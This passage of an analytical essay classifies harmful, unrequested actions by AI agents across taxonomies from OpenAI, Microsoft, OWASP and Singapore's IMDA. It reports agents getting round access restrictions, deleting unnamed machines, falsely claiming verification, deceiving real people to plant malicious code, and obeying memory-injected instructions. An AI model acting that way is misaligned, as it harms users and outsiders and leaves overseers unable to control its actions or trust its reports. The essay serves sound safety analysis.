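In 2023, Shavit and colleagues suggested testing an agent's subtasks separately. They described a deployer whose agent solved problems with Amazon's cloud service, and who tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning one by one. Where an agent has too many subtasks for this, they suggested starting with risky actions such as payments. They acknowledged that such tests don't show whether the agent can reliably chain the subtasks together, and that many things can happen that nobody will think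 to test for. The best answer they had was to test the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

### When many agents fail at once

Shavit and colleagues use the term "correlated failures" for cases in which many AI systems fail at the same time or in the same way. Developers often train models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may have the same weaknesses. An adversarial prompt that works on one language model may therefore work on others. A power cut can also stop many agents at once, and agents that communicate can pass errors to one another.

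The paper's example is a company that uses chatbots to approve loans. The chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. Then a rare fault takes down all the chatbots at once, and loan approval stops. If the company receives 1,000 applications a day, staff who usually handle ten of them suddenly face all 1,000.

The risk of a day of total failure is hard to see in the average failure rate. One such day in a year raises the annual average only from 1% to about 1.3%, and nothing unusual appears in the records beforehand. Shavit and colleagues note that a worried employee may struggle to justify paying for enough staff to cover an event that seems hypothetical.

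The example also complicates the distinction between useless and damaging results. If one chatbot fails to process an application, a person takes over and the delay is short. If all the chatbots fail at once, there aren't enough people to take over, and some applicants may lose the house they were trying to buy, even though no individual chatbot has done anything worse than before. Shavit and colleagues discuss such cases under the indirect impacts of agents, separately from their seven practices, and suggest broader monitoring and fallback arrangements that can survive a mass failure.

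### Harmful mistakes in OpenAI's later documents

OpenAI eventually separated harmful mistakes from ordinary poor performance, but the category's name and boundaries have kept changing. The clearest early version is in the Operator System Card of January 2025. It sorts risks by which party is "misaligned": a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a website that is hostile to the agent. These correspond closely to abuse, failure and vulnerability, except that a mistake now has to harm the user or someone else. The harm can range from a typo in an email to a transfer of money to the wrong person. An agent that only fails to find cake ingredients would fall outside the definition, unless the lost time counts as harm.

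The boundary between mistakes and attacks is less clear. The card puts hostile websites in a separate class but later calls prompt injection "the final category for model mistakes". This makes some sense because an agent that obeys a malicious web page has mistaken the page's instructions for the user's, and confirmations can stop the resulting action whether it came from an attack or an ordinary mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Operator in his newsletter thezvi, added that websites can cause trouble accidentally as well as intentionally. A confusing checkout page that adds travel insurance by default might mislead an agent without being an attack.

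OpenAI later reported a case of roughly this kind. The company had told its long-running model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to OpenAI, the model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. The people who wrote the benchmark were not attackers, and OpenAI had not asked for the public post. The company called such behaviour "unwanted actions" and paused access to the model while it built new tests and a monitor that reviews whole runs.

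Two OpenAI documents from May 2025 show that the category was unsettled. An update on a new version of Operator kept mistakes as the "second harm category", covering actions misaligned with the user's intent. *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), about the programming agent Codex, again groups poor work with damage. Its class of mistakes includes both buggy code and the accidental destruction of data that Codex might cause outside its closed environment. But it puts false claims of having completed a task in a separate class, because users may believe that important work is done when it isn't.

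By 2026 OpenAI was treating data destruction as a separate kind of harm. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has a section on avoiding data-destructive actions, which warns that a simple request like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete files permanently. Earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they encountered changes the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. It also created a test for destructive actions. The 2023 paper left out this sort of technical remedy for unrequested harmful actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) also covers "accidental data-destructive actions" in a separate section from prompt injection.

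OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows why it matters to measure harm separately from task success. Its destructive-actions test has one score for avoiding unwanted overwrites and another for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoidance, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83. Both scored 0.44 on the combined measure. If the scores are shares of test runs, the older model made unwanted overwrites in 12% of runs and the newer one in 17%, an increase that the combined score does not show. In many of the other runs, the models avoided unwanted overwrites but did not complete the task correctly.

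The comparison has limits. The test deliberately places data where an agent might overwrite it, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also gave earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. OpenAI fairly describes the new avoidance score as "slightly below" the old one, but the rate of overwriting rose by about two fifths.

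In the same card, OpenAI also grades misaligned behaviour by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not observed GPT-5.6 Sol acting on one. To compare models, the company had each continue coding sessions from its internal use, with another model simulating the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rate remained low. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the reason.

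One incident from internal use illustrates this persistence. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one). When the agent could not find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them, possibly losing unsaved work. An agent that had stopped and reported that it could not find the machines would also have failed at the task. The 2023 definition puts both outcomes in the same class, but the severity scale separates them.

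The scale does not isolate harmful mistakes either, because it also covers deception, such as claiming to have verified a calculation that the model never performed. OpenAI still describes some incidents as accidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a few cases while running with full access and no sandbox. The model had tried to change a setting for a temporary directory and wiped the user's entire home directory instead. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". The deletion resembles the slips that Jones and colleagues exclude from unintended behaviour, whereas the choice of three substitute machines was deliberate.

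OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, use a broader category. One, on preparations for the release, lists unauthorised, misaligned actions by the model as a separate pathway to cyber harm, even where no user is malicious. The safety overview groups unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and the circumvention of controls as "misaligned and potentially destructive actions", and distinguishes them from prompt injection. The system card also treats harmful requests from users separately. The resulting division resembles the three-part one of 2023, with damaging actions in place of failures in general.

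OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take such actions in realistic browsing and office settings. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These are the company's own measurements, and they cover far more than unwanted purchases. The plane ticket would finally fit clearly under unauthorised transactions, provided that giving an agent a card for baking supplies does not also authorise it to buy a flight.

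## Excessive, erroneous and unauthorised actions in taxonomies since 2025

OpenAI's documents describe its own models, but since 2025 other organisations have published taxonomies for anyone who builds, buys or audits an agent. Most of these taxonomies mix accidents with attacks. They are easier to compare if we check which entry in each would cover a harmful act that the user did not request when no attacker was present.

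### Microsoft's two axes

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures. The team listed failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, asked other groups in the company to vet the list, and interviewed outside practitioners. It then sorted the failures along two axes.

One axis separates security from safety. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes the system's goal. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for example when some users get worse service than others. The other axis separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing failures, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more once the system can act. Faults in the messages that agents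 send each other are novel, while hallucination is an existing failure.

The white paper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes 27 failure modes. It classes ten as novel (six in security, four in safety) and 17 as existing (ten in security, seven in safety).

In the security half, 14 of the 16 entries come with a sample scenario in which somebody attacks or cheats the system. The exceptions are excessive agency and loss of data provenance, in which agents pass information along without its labels and end up showing a user classified data. Press coverage also emphasised attacks. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) gave three examples of the novel failures: compromising an agent, injecting a rogue one, and impersonating a legitimate one.

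### Three entries that need no attacker

Three of the 27 entries fit an unrequested harmful action closely.

In the white paper, "misinterpretation of instructions" is an existing safety failure. In its scenario, a user discussing one record in a database table tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

Bryan and colleagues classify "excessive agency" as an existing security failure, in which an agent has too little scoping and direction and so does more than people expect. In their scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice on helping an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes it without consulting the manager.

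"Prioritization leading to user safety issues" is a novel safety failure in which an agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. In one of the white paper's examples, an agent that has to add new entries to a database deletes all the existing ones to make room when storage runs low. In another, an agent goes ahead with a laboratory experiment that produces a harmful compound while people are in the lab.

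The plane ticket in the cheesecake case could fit any of the three categories. It is a misinterpretation if the agent thought it had to shop in Japan, and excessive agency if the deployer gave it an unrestricted card and little guidance. It is a matter of prioritisation if the agent knew the price of the flight and put the cake ahead of the user's money, although lost money is a weak example of a safety issue.

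The white paper's scenarios overlap in the same way. The agent that deleted the table had permission to delete tables, which it may not have needed for work on individual records. The deletion could therefore be classified as both misinterpretation, which is an error by the model, and excessive agency, which results from the permissions the deployer allowed.

A company that divides the work along Microsoft's axes would give the case of the dismissed employee to its security team and the deleted table to its responsible-AI team, even though narrower permissions or an approval step would help with both.

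Classifying excessive agency under security is also a little odd. The dismissal mainly harms the person who lost her job, which fits the definition of a safety failure better. It arguably also damages the integrity of the personnel system, which now records a decision that nobody made. The classification probably arose because the term came from software security, where people already used it for applications built on language models.

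Bryan and colleagues also describe eight effects that failures can have. One is "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose its user or creator does not want. They say that attacks, flawed data or flawed models can cause it, but they list it as a potential effect of all six novel security failures and none of the four novel safety failures. The label therefore applies to a hacked agent but not to one that empties a database to make room for new entries.

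Another effect, "impact outside intended environment", would fit the plane ticket case quite well. The white paper does not list it under any of the ten novel failures, and it does not assign effects to the existing ones.

### Excessive agency and its three root causes

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. It traces excessive agency to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

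Functionality is excessive when an agent has tools its task does not require, such as a flight-booking tool on an agent that orders groceries. The blog essay *Excessive Agency* illustrates excessive permissions with an assistant that has full access to a database or mailbox when narrow, read-only access would do. Autonomy is excessive when the model can act or chain decisions without enough validation or human control. The essay argues that each of these creates some risk alone, and that together they make the model more likely to act beyond its intended role.

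In the cheesecake case, each cause has a different fix. The deployer could remove the booking tool, put a spending limit on the card, or require approval before payment. Any of these would probably have stopped the purchase. The deployer can also check for all three kinds of excess before anything goes wrong by comparing the agent's tools, permissions and approval rules with its task.

The comparison is harder when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol needed permission to delete virtual machines because its user had asked it to delete three, but it deleted three that the user had not named. A deployer could have limited the permission to the named machines, but then somebody would have to set new permissions for every request, which removes much of the convenience of using an agent.

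An agent can also cause harm without excessive permissions. Suppose the database agent can delete single records but not tables. If it misreads "get rid of it", it deletes the wrong record rather than a whole table. Tight permissions reduce the damage from the mistake but do not prevent it.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, has entries for tool misuse and rogue agents. The names alone don't make clear which entry would cover an agent buying a plane ticket nobody asked for, because an agent can misuse a payment tool on its own initiative or under an attacker's control.

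### Erroneous and unauthorised actions in Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that deploy agents. The government's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, gave "unauthorised or erroneous actions" as its example of the new risks that agents bring.

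The framework lists five harmful outcomes that organisations should expect when agents malfunction:

- erroneous actions, which are simply incorrect, such as making an appointment for the wrong date or writing flawed code
- unauthorised actions, which fall outside the agent's "permitted scope or authority"
- biased or unfair actions, such as favouring some vendors in procurement
- data breaches, in which the agent exposes or manipulates sensitive data
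- disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a company's live code

A data breach or a disruption may or may not involve an attacker. The first two outcomes do not require one, so the framework passes the test more easily than Microsoft's does. It is less clear which of those two outcomes would cover a given act.

IMDA's example of an unauthorised action is one that the agent takes without first seeking a person's approval when a rule requires it to. An action is therefore erroneous if it is incorrect and unauthorised if the agent was not allowed to take it, so the same action can be both.

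| What the agent does | Correct? | Allowed? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the right ingredients for the wrong day | No | Yes | Erroneous |
| Orders the right ingredients but skips a required approval | Yes | No | Unauthorised |
| Buys the plane ticket although the user ruled out travel | No | No | Both |
| Buys the plane ticket when nobody has mentioned travel | No | Unclear | Erroneous, perhaps also unauthorised |

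The answer for the original case, in the last row, depends on what "authority" means. IMDA uses the word in two ways. In its explanation of how agents work, authority means an agent's action-space, the actions that its tools and permissions make available. In this sense, an agent with a stored card and no spending limit has the authority to buy a flight, so the purchase is only erroneous. In the definition of unauthorised actions, however, an agent can exceed its authority by doing something that its software allows but a company rule forbids.

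In version 1.5, published in May 2026, IMDA changed its description of action-space from what the agent "is permitted to take" to what it "can take", which makes authority more clearly a technical matter. But IMDA also added "explicit human instruction" to the rules that an agent might break, where the January version had mentioned only company policies and standard operating procedures. A user who tells the agent to ask before spending more than fifty dollars now sets a limit, even if the software doesn't enforce it.

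The added phrase covers important cases, such as a user telling a coding agent to leave a live database alone. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025. The phrase helps less when users state no limits. Most users of a shopping agent, for example, would not think to rule out international flights. If only explicit rules count, most unrequested harmful actions will be classed as erroneous, and the unauthorised category will mainly cover actions that users and companies remembered to forbid.

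The other three outcomes create further overlap because they describe the damage rather than the action. An agent that wrongly deletes a company's code has taken an erroneous action and disrupted a connected system. If it skipped an approval step, the action was also unauthorised. The framework has no rule for choosing between these categories, which is reasonable in guidance on what to watch for but makes incidents harder to count.

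IMDA lists the sources of these risks separately. An agent may plan badly because the model hallucinates or because it misinterprets what the user intends, which IMDA calls "semantic misalignment". It may also choose the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong input. In the plane ticket case, the source is a misread intention and the outcome is an erroneous action. The January version's entry on planning mentioned only hallucination, and version 1.5 added semantic misalignment.

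### Two revisions in 2026

Microsoft revised its taxonomy in June 2026, a few weeks after Singapore. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced seven new failure modes:

- supply chain compromise, in which a plug-in or tool description from a third party carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal
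- inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it does not have
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, using text or images that look harmless to people
- session context contamination, in which an adversary plants information early in a session to bias later steps
- abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools
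- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or architecture, such as the names of its tools or the rules that trigger an approval request

Of the seven, only disclosure can happen without an attacker, since an agent may reveal such details to anyone who asks. Microsoft includes it largely because attackers can use the details later. The plane ticket example fits none of the seven and still belongs under one of the 2025 entries.

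The change in evidence helps explain this. The 2025 version drew on interviews, threat modelling across the company and the red team's early experience, while the 2026 version draws on twelve months of red-team engagements with deployed agents. Red teamers usually play the attacker, so nearly every failure they produce involves one. Microsoft reports that its testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency", but they were trying to do so, and the finding does not show how often an agent skips an approval step during ordinary work.

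Microsoft's other figures have the same bias. It cites 99 entries from 2025 for MCP-related software in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It also cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform launched in January 2026. Both figures count flaws that an attacker could exploit. Such a catalogue would not normally include a case where an agent misread a request, however much damage it did.

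The only experiment in the 2025 white paper also tested an attack. Bryan and colleagues sent an email assistant a message with a planted instruction to forward correspondence about internal code to an outsider. The assistant stored the instruction in its memory and later obeyed it in four of ten relevant emails. The attack failed in the others because the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When the team told it to check first, the attack's success rate rose above 80%, so a change that makes an assistant more consistent also made it easier to exploit. The white paper has no similar experiment on harm without an attacker.

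IMDA used different evidence for Singapore's revision, namely feedback from more than 60 companies. The additions include several risks from agents working together, almost none of which require an attacker. Two agents may interpret the same user's intention differently and work towards different goals. A customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Pricing agents at competing companies may observe each other and converge on higher prices without being told to collude.

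Microsoft and IMDA both studied OpenClaw. Microsoft cited its vulnerabilities and the malicious plug-ins in its marketplace, while IMDA advised companies not to create a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. IMDA also recommended enforcing human approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. This advice is equally useful against attacks and an agent's own mistakes.

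Part of the difference comes from the audience, since Microsoft is writing for security engineers and red teamers, who need to know about attacks. Red teaming does not have to produce this bias, which comes from what the testers set out to find. Jones and colleagues similarly searched for harm, but their AutoElicit system used only harmless requests and still found plenty of harm. A red team with the same brief could fill the safety half of Microsoft's taxonomy.

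Some of Microsoft's new precautions would help in either case. The company recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse, and suggests that approval requests summarise the underlying tool call instead of repeating the agent's own description. This prevents an attacker from disguising a malicious payment, and would also prevent a confused agent from asking its user to approve "supplies for a Japanese cheesecake" when it is actually buying a flight.

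### One label or several

IMDA's list of outcomes and Microsoft's list of failures share a weakness in that both mix different kinds of entry, so one event can match several. Two other schemes deal with this overlap more openly.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, published the Agentic Risk and Capability framework in December 2025. The framework sorts risks by whether they arise from a system's components, design or capabilities. IMDA drew on it to describe an agent's components, such as the model, instructions, tools and memory.

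The plane ticket falls under all three headings. The model, which is a component, misread the request. The design had no approval step before payment. The capability to make purchases turned the mistake into a loss. A deployer who checks all three headings before releasing an agent has three chances to notice the danger, but someone counting incidents afterwards would have to choose one heading or count the ticket three times.

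AgentDoG, a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, avoids the choice by classifying every event on three separate dimensions: the source of the risk, the failure mode and the harm. The table applies these dimensions to cases from this and earlier sections, using plain descriptions instead of AgentDoG's labels.

| Event | Source of the risk | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the request and buys a plane ticket | Ambiguous request | Makes the wrong plan | User loses money |
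| Agent obeys a poisoned recipe page and buys the ticket | Attacker's text | Treats data as instructions | User loses money |
| Personnel agent dismisses an employee | Vague instructions and broad access | Acts when it should only advise | Employee loses a job |
| Database agent deletes old entries to make room | Narrow objective | Puts the objective ahead of existing data | Organisation loses data |

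The two tickets involve the same harm but different sources. A bank could group them together because both leave it with the same disputed payment, while a developer could separate them because they need different repairs. Anyone writing a single list has to decide in advance which of these readers matters more.

Separate dimensions also need fewer labels. Three dimensions with five values each can describe 125 kinds of event with 15 labels, whereas a single list would need 125. They also allow partial classification. If nobody can establish why the agent bought the ticket, the source can stay blank while the harm is still recorded.

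Mixed lists are also hard to translate into one another. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found in 2026 that agentic risks correspond only weakly to the categories in other frameworks. For example, Microsoft's entry for bypassing human approval requires a "threat actor" who exploits a flaw or wears the user down. An agent that skips the approval step of its own accord does not meet that definition, although under the taxonomy from Singapore's IMDA it has clearly taken an unauthorised action. Microsoft's nearest alternative is excessive agency, which in IMDA's terms could be either an erroneous or an unauthorised action. A company that translated its incident records from one scheme to the other would have to reread many of them.

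### Whether people would choose the same category

A taxonomy is of limited use for counting incidents if two people put the same event in different categories. Researchers can test for this by having several people classify the same events and measuring how often they agree.

The percentage of incidents on which reviewers agree can be misleading, because some of that agreement may be due to chance. If two reviewers each label 90% of incidents erroneous and the rest unauthorised, choosing at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For these reviewers, 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero, and 91% agreement gives only 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. The correction would matter for Singapore's categories if users seldom state explicit limits, since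 nearly all incidents would then be classified as erroneous.

Microsoft Research's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* (2026) describes AgentRx, a tool for finding where an agent's run went wrong, and a collection of 115 failed runs that people labelled by hand. The runs come from retail and service tasks, the management of real technical incidents, and open-ended work with files and the web. For each run, AgentRx is designed to identify the "critical failure step", the first error from which the agent could not recover, and to assign one of nine causes.

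AgentRx converts the records into a common format, then generates rules from the agent's tool descriptions and the task's policies, such as a rule against deleting data without the user's confirmation. It checks each step against the applicable rules and logs violations with evidence. Finally, a language model uses this log to choose the critical step and the cause. In one example, a shopping assistant looked up a product and wrongly reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx traced the failure to that step and classified it as a misinterpretation of the tool's output.

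Microsoft Research reports that AgentRx's accuracy in locating the critical step was 23.6 percentage points higher than that of simply prompting a language model, and that it improved the identification of causes by 22.9%. Both figures depend on the human labels being correct. The announcement gives no figure for how often the labellers agreed, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining errors are the tool's or reflect cases on which people would also differ. The collection is also small, averaging fewer than 13 runs per cause.

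The plane ticket would not be easy to classify under the nine causes. "Intent–Plan Misalignment" fits if the agent misread the user's goal and planned accordingly. "Plan Adherence Failure" includes actions that were not in the plan, so it fits if the agent planned to shop locally but bought a flight anyway. A reviewer has to know the plan to choose between them. Another cause covers requests that leave out necessary information, but only when the agent could not proceed, so an agent that guessed wrongly belongs under a different cause.

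The list also doesn't cover damage. One cause it lists is a safety restriction stopping the agent, which may be the best possible outcome of a bad plan. Because the collection consists of failed runs, it may omit agents that complete their task but do harm along the way, like the agent that reduced customer churn by harassing people.

Separate dimensions would show what reviewers disagree about, but would not remove the disagreement. Two reviewers who can't settle whether the agent misread the request or filled a gap in it badly can still both record that the user paid for an unwanted flight. If they agree 80% of the time on each of AgentDoG's three dimensions, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three for about 51% of events.

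## Scope creep and the limits of a request

Scope creep occurs when an agent's actions go beyond what the request covers, whether or not its permissions allow them. For example, an agent might buy a plane ticket that its user didn't ask for. Two reviewers who disagree about why the agent bought the ticket will usually agree that the user hadn't asked for it. Managers used the term long before AI agents existed, for projects that gradually grow past what the parties agreed.

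### Requested, permitted and endorsed actions

Scope creep is any action the request does not cover. Whether it does harm depends on how three sets of actions overlap. Requested actions are those the request covers, including unstated steps the task plainly needs, such as opening a shop's website. Permitted actions are those the agent's tools and rules allow. Endorsed actions are those the user would approve of on reflection, knowing what the agent could have known at the time.

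Suppose a user sends an agent to buy cheesecake ingredients. The agent can read and send her email and can spend up to $50 at a time on one registered card. The deployer has told it not to use any other payment method.

While searching a user's mailbox for her address, an agent finds that a shop charged her twice last month, and it writes to the shop to ask for a refund. She hadn't requested this, but its permissions allowed it and she is pleased. A rule against all scope creep would have prevented the refund.

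The agent then sees that members pay no delivery fee and buys her a year's membership for $48. The permissions allow this too, but she wouldn't endorse it, because she orders from the shop about twice a year. The plane ticket in the cheesecake case is the same kind of action, but more expensive.

When the agent tries to pay for the ingredients, the bank declines the user's card. The agent finds her partner's card number in an old email and uses that. The ingredients arrive on time, but the deployer had forbidden the agent to use the partner's card. The user might approve, but her approval wouldn't be enough because the money belongs to her partner.

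If the software had blocked every other card, the agent could not have made that last purchase. An agent can take a forbidden action only if the software does not fully enforce the rule or the agent finds a way round the software. "Excessive agency" means that an agent is allowed to do more than its task requires, while Singapore's "unauthorised actions" are those the agent is not allowed to take. Neither term distinguishes the welcome refund from the unwanted membership.

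An agent can also do harm without any scope creep. If a user tells it to delete all her email from before 2025, forgetting that her lease is in there, the agent can delete the lease while doing only what she requested.

### Permissions that widen over months

Project managers usually use "scope creep" to mean a gradual expansion, and agents are prone to that as well. A user lets an agent read her email in January. In March she lets it send replies, because she is tired of pasting them in herself. She adds a payment card in May, and in July she turns off the confirmation for small purchases. Each change has a good reason, and the agent never goes beyond a request. But by August the agent can pay invoices and write to her employer, even when its task is only to look up a cake recipe.

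Permissions can also combine to allow actions that no single one allows. An agent that can read email can find invoices, and if it also has a payment card, it can pay any of them, including one meant for somebody else. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of permissions, from ten pairs with five permissions to 45 with ten.

Reviewing single runs won't reveal this kind of creep, since the permissions allowed every action in the log. Somebody has to compare the permissions with the tasks the agent still does. Shavit and colleagues propose that when an agent runs too long without supervision, the deployer can make it time out until a person has reviewed and reauthorised it. Permissions could expire in the same way.

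A permission can also become more dangerous while its wording stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given agents open internet access in some tests to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had judged the risk of this access acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough as models improved. In July 2026, some of the agents used their access to act against outsiders.

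### Underspecification and default assumptions

Neither of the 2023 papers uses the term scope creep. Chan and colleagues trace the problem to underspecification, which they also use to distinguish agents from older automated decision-making: "we might specify a task, but not how to solve that task". On this account, it is unclear from the start which actions a request covers, and the less a user writes, the more the agent has to decide. Underspecification explains the delivery membership well, because nobody had told the agent whether to spend money to save money, but it explains the partner's card less well, because the deployer had been specific and the agent went ahead anyway.

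The comparison with principal-agent theory covers both cases because the theory allows the agent and the user to differ in incentives as well as knowledge. The agent may have bought the membership because it didn't know how often the user shops there. Its use of the partner's card looks more like a difference in incentives, if its training rewarded little besides completed purchases.

Shavit and colleagues mostly try to supply the missing knowledge. They consider having an agent first ask users about their goals and preferences, but expect the answers to be unclear or incomplete almost every time, because people "don't want to have to tell their life story" to get help with a cake. They therefore propose default assumptions, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". For an agent that knows nothing about a particular user, they suggest preferring the least disruptive action that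 still achieves the goal. Users should often be able to overrule these defaults with a specific request, although an agent may need to refuse if the user intends harm.

A default against spending would probably have prevented the membership purchase. But a shopping agent has to spend something, so the default can only mean spending no more than the errand needs, and the agent still has to work out what that is.

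Defaults can also conflict, which Shavit and colleagues list as an open question. Suppose a user asks an agent to make room on a full laptop. It could delete old files for free, or keep every file by paying three dollars a month for online storage. A default against spending money favours deletion, while a default against disruption favours the subscription. A developer could rank the two defaults, but a ranking that suits a student with little money and no important files would be wrong for a photographer.

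The rule of choosing the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal has a further weakness. If every action that would achieve the goal is bad, the agent still chooses one of them. An agent that wrongly believes it can get the right cream cheese only in Japan could follow the rule faithfully and book the flight.

A ceiling on *D*(*a*) would help, because the agent would stop and report the problem if even the smallest *D*(*a*) were above it. But no single ceiling suits every task, since one that is right for baking a cake would stop an agent from helping someone move house. The developer also has to decide whose disruption counts, since using the partner's card hardly disrupts the user.

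### When to ask

Shavit and colleagues also suggest training or prompting agents to notice when they are unsure what the user wants and to ask, especially if the answer might change what they do. They think well-timed questions may give users a better experience than an app with many settings.

An agent should ask the user before acting when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose an interruption takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. A 30% chance of choosing the wrong brand of cream cheese, at a loss of $2, comes to 60 cents, so the agent should buy one without asking. A 10% chance that the user doesn't want a $1,200 flight comes to $120, so the agent should ask.

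The calculation depends on the agent's own estimate of *p*. If the agent has misread the request but puts the chance of error at one in 2,000, it again calculates an expected loss of 60 cents on the flight and buys the ticket without asking. Asking therefore helps mainly when the agent recognizes that it may be wrong.

Frequent questions also use up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Twenty questions at half a minute each take ten minutes, and the user could have ordered the ingredients herself in that time. Answering also reduces privacy, since a useful answer about a budget reveals something about her finances, and one about a guest's allergies reveals something about the guest's health.

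Even a full set of answers wouldn't address an AI system's incentives. Shavit and colleagues point to systems that pander, telling users what they seem likely to believe instead of what is true. Such a system may understand its user well and still pursue the wrong objective.

### What permissions cannot express

The model developer, the deployer or the user can limit an agent's actions directly. These limits are based on features that software can check, such as an amount, a recipient or a file type. But whether a user wants an action usually depends on its purpose, which is harder for software to check.

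The $50 limit in the shopping example allowed the unwanted $48 membership but would have blocked a $70 order for ingredients the user wanted. Raising the limit to $75 would allow that order but also larger mistakes, and lowering it to $40 would stop the membership but also many ordinary orders. No limit could block the membership and allow the ingredients, because the membership costs less. Similarly, an agent without permission to send email can't send anything embarrassing, but it can't ask for the refund either.

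Shavit and colleagues accept that deployers must weigh such limits against the usefulness lost. They also expect hard limits to become less effective as agents grow more capable.

Permissions are still the best remedy for some actions. If a user never wants an agent to touch her pension, she can block its access without the agent needing to understand why. Permissions work less well for the many actions she would welcome on one day and resent on another.

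### The AISI incident of July 2026

The incident behind AISI's report began during a routine test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside simulated networks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

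The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

These proportions are weak evidence of how often agents exceed their scope elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and it left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions.

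The instructions were incomplete as well. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify how the agents could use the open internet. The software allowed them to contact outsiders and the prompt didn't expressly forbid it, although nobody at AISI would have endorsed what they did. AISI had not thought instructions about internet use were clearly necessary for models with alignment training, so in effect it was relying on the models' defaults.

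In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. In that situation, "the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal" gives no protection. The mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because in other runs they had the instructions they needed and did so anyway.

OpenAI describes another incident from the same summer, involving a different kind of error. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access and gave them a fictional target to attack. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the fictional name happened to match a real website, which a model then broke into. The wording of the request covered that site, and the model appears to have thought it was part of the exercise, but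 the people who wrote the request obviously hadn't meant a real company. An agent can therefore follow the wording of a request and still exceed the scope its user intended.

### Knowing the limit and respecting it

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated too. If it sincerely believed this, AISI's incident would resemble the one at Irregular. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the evaluation in simulation. The paper found that the model's reasons for believing its targets were simulated were often invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people.

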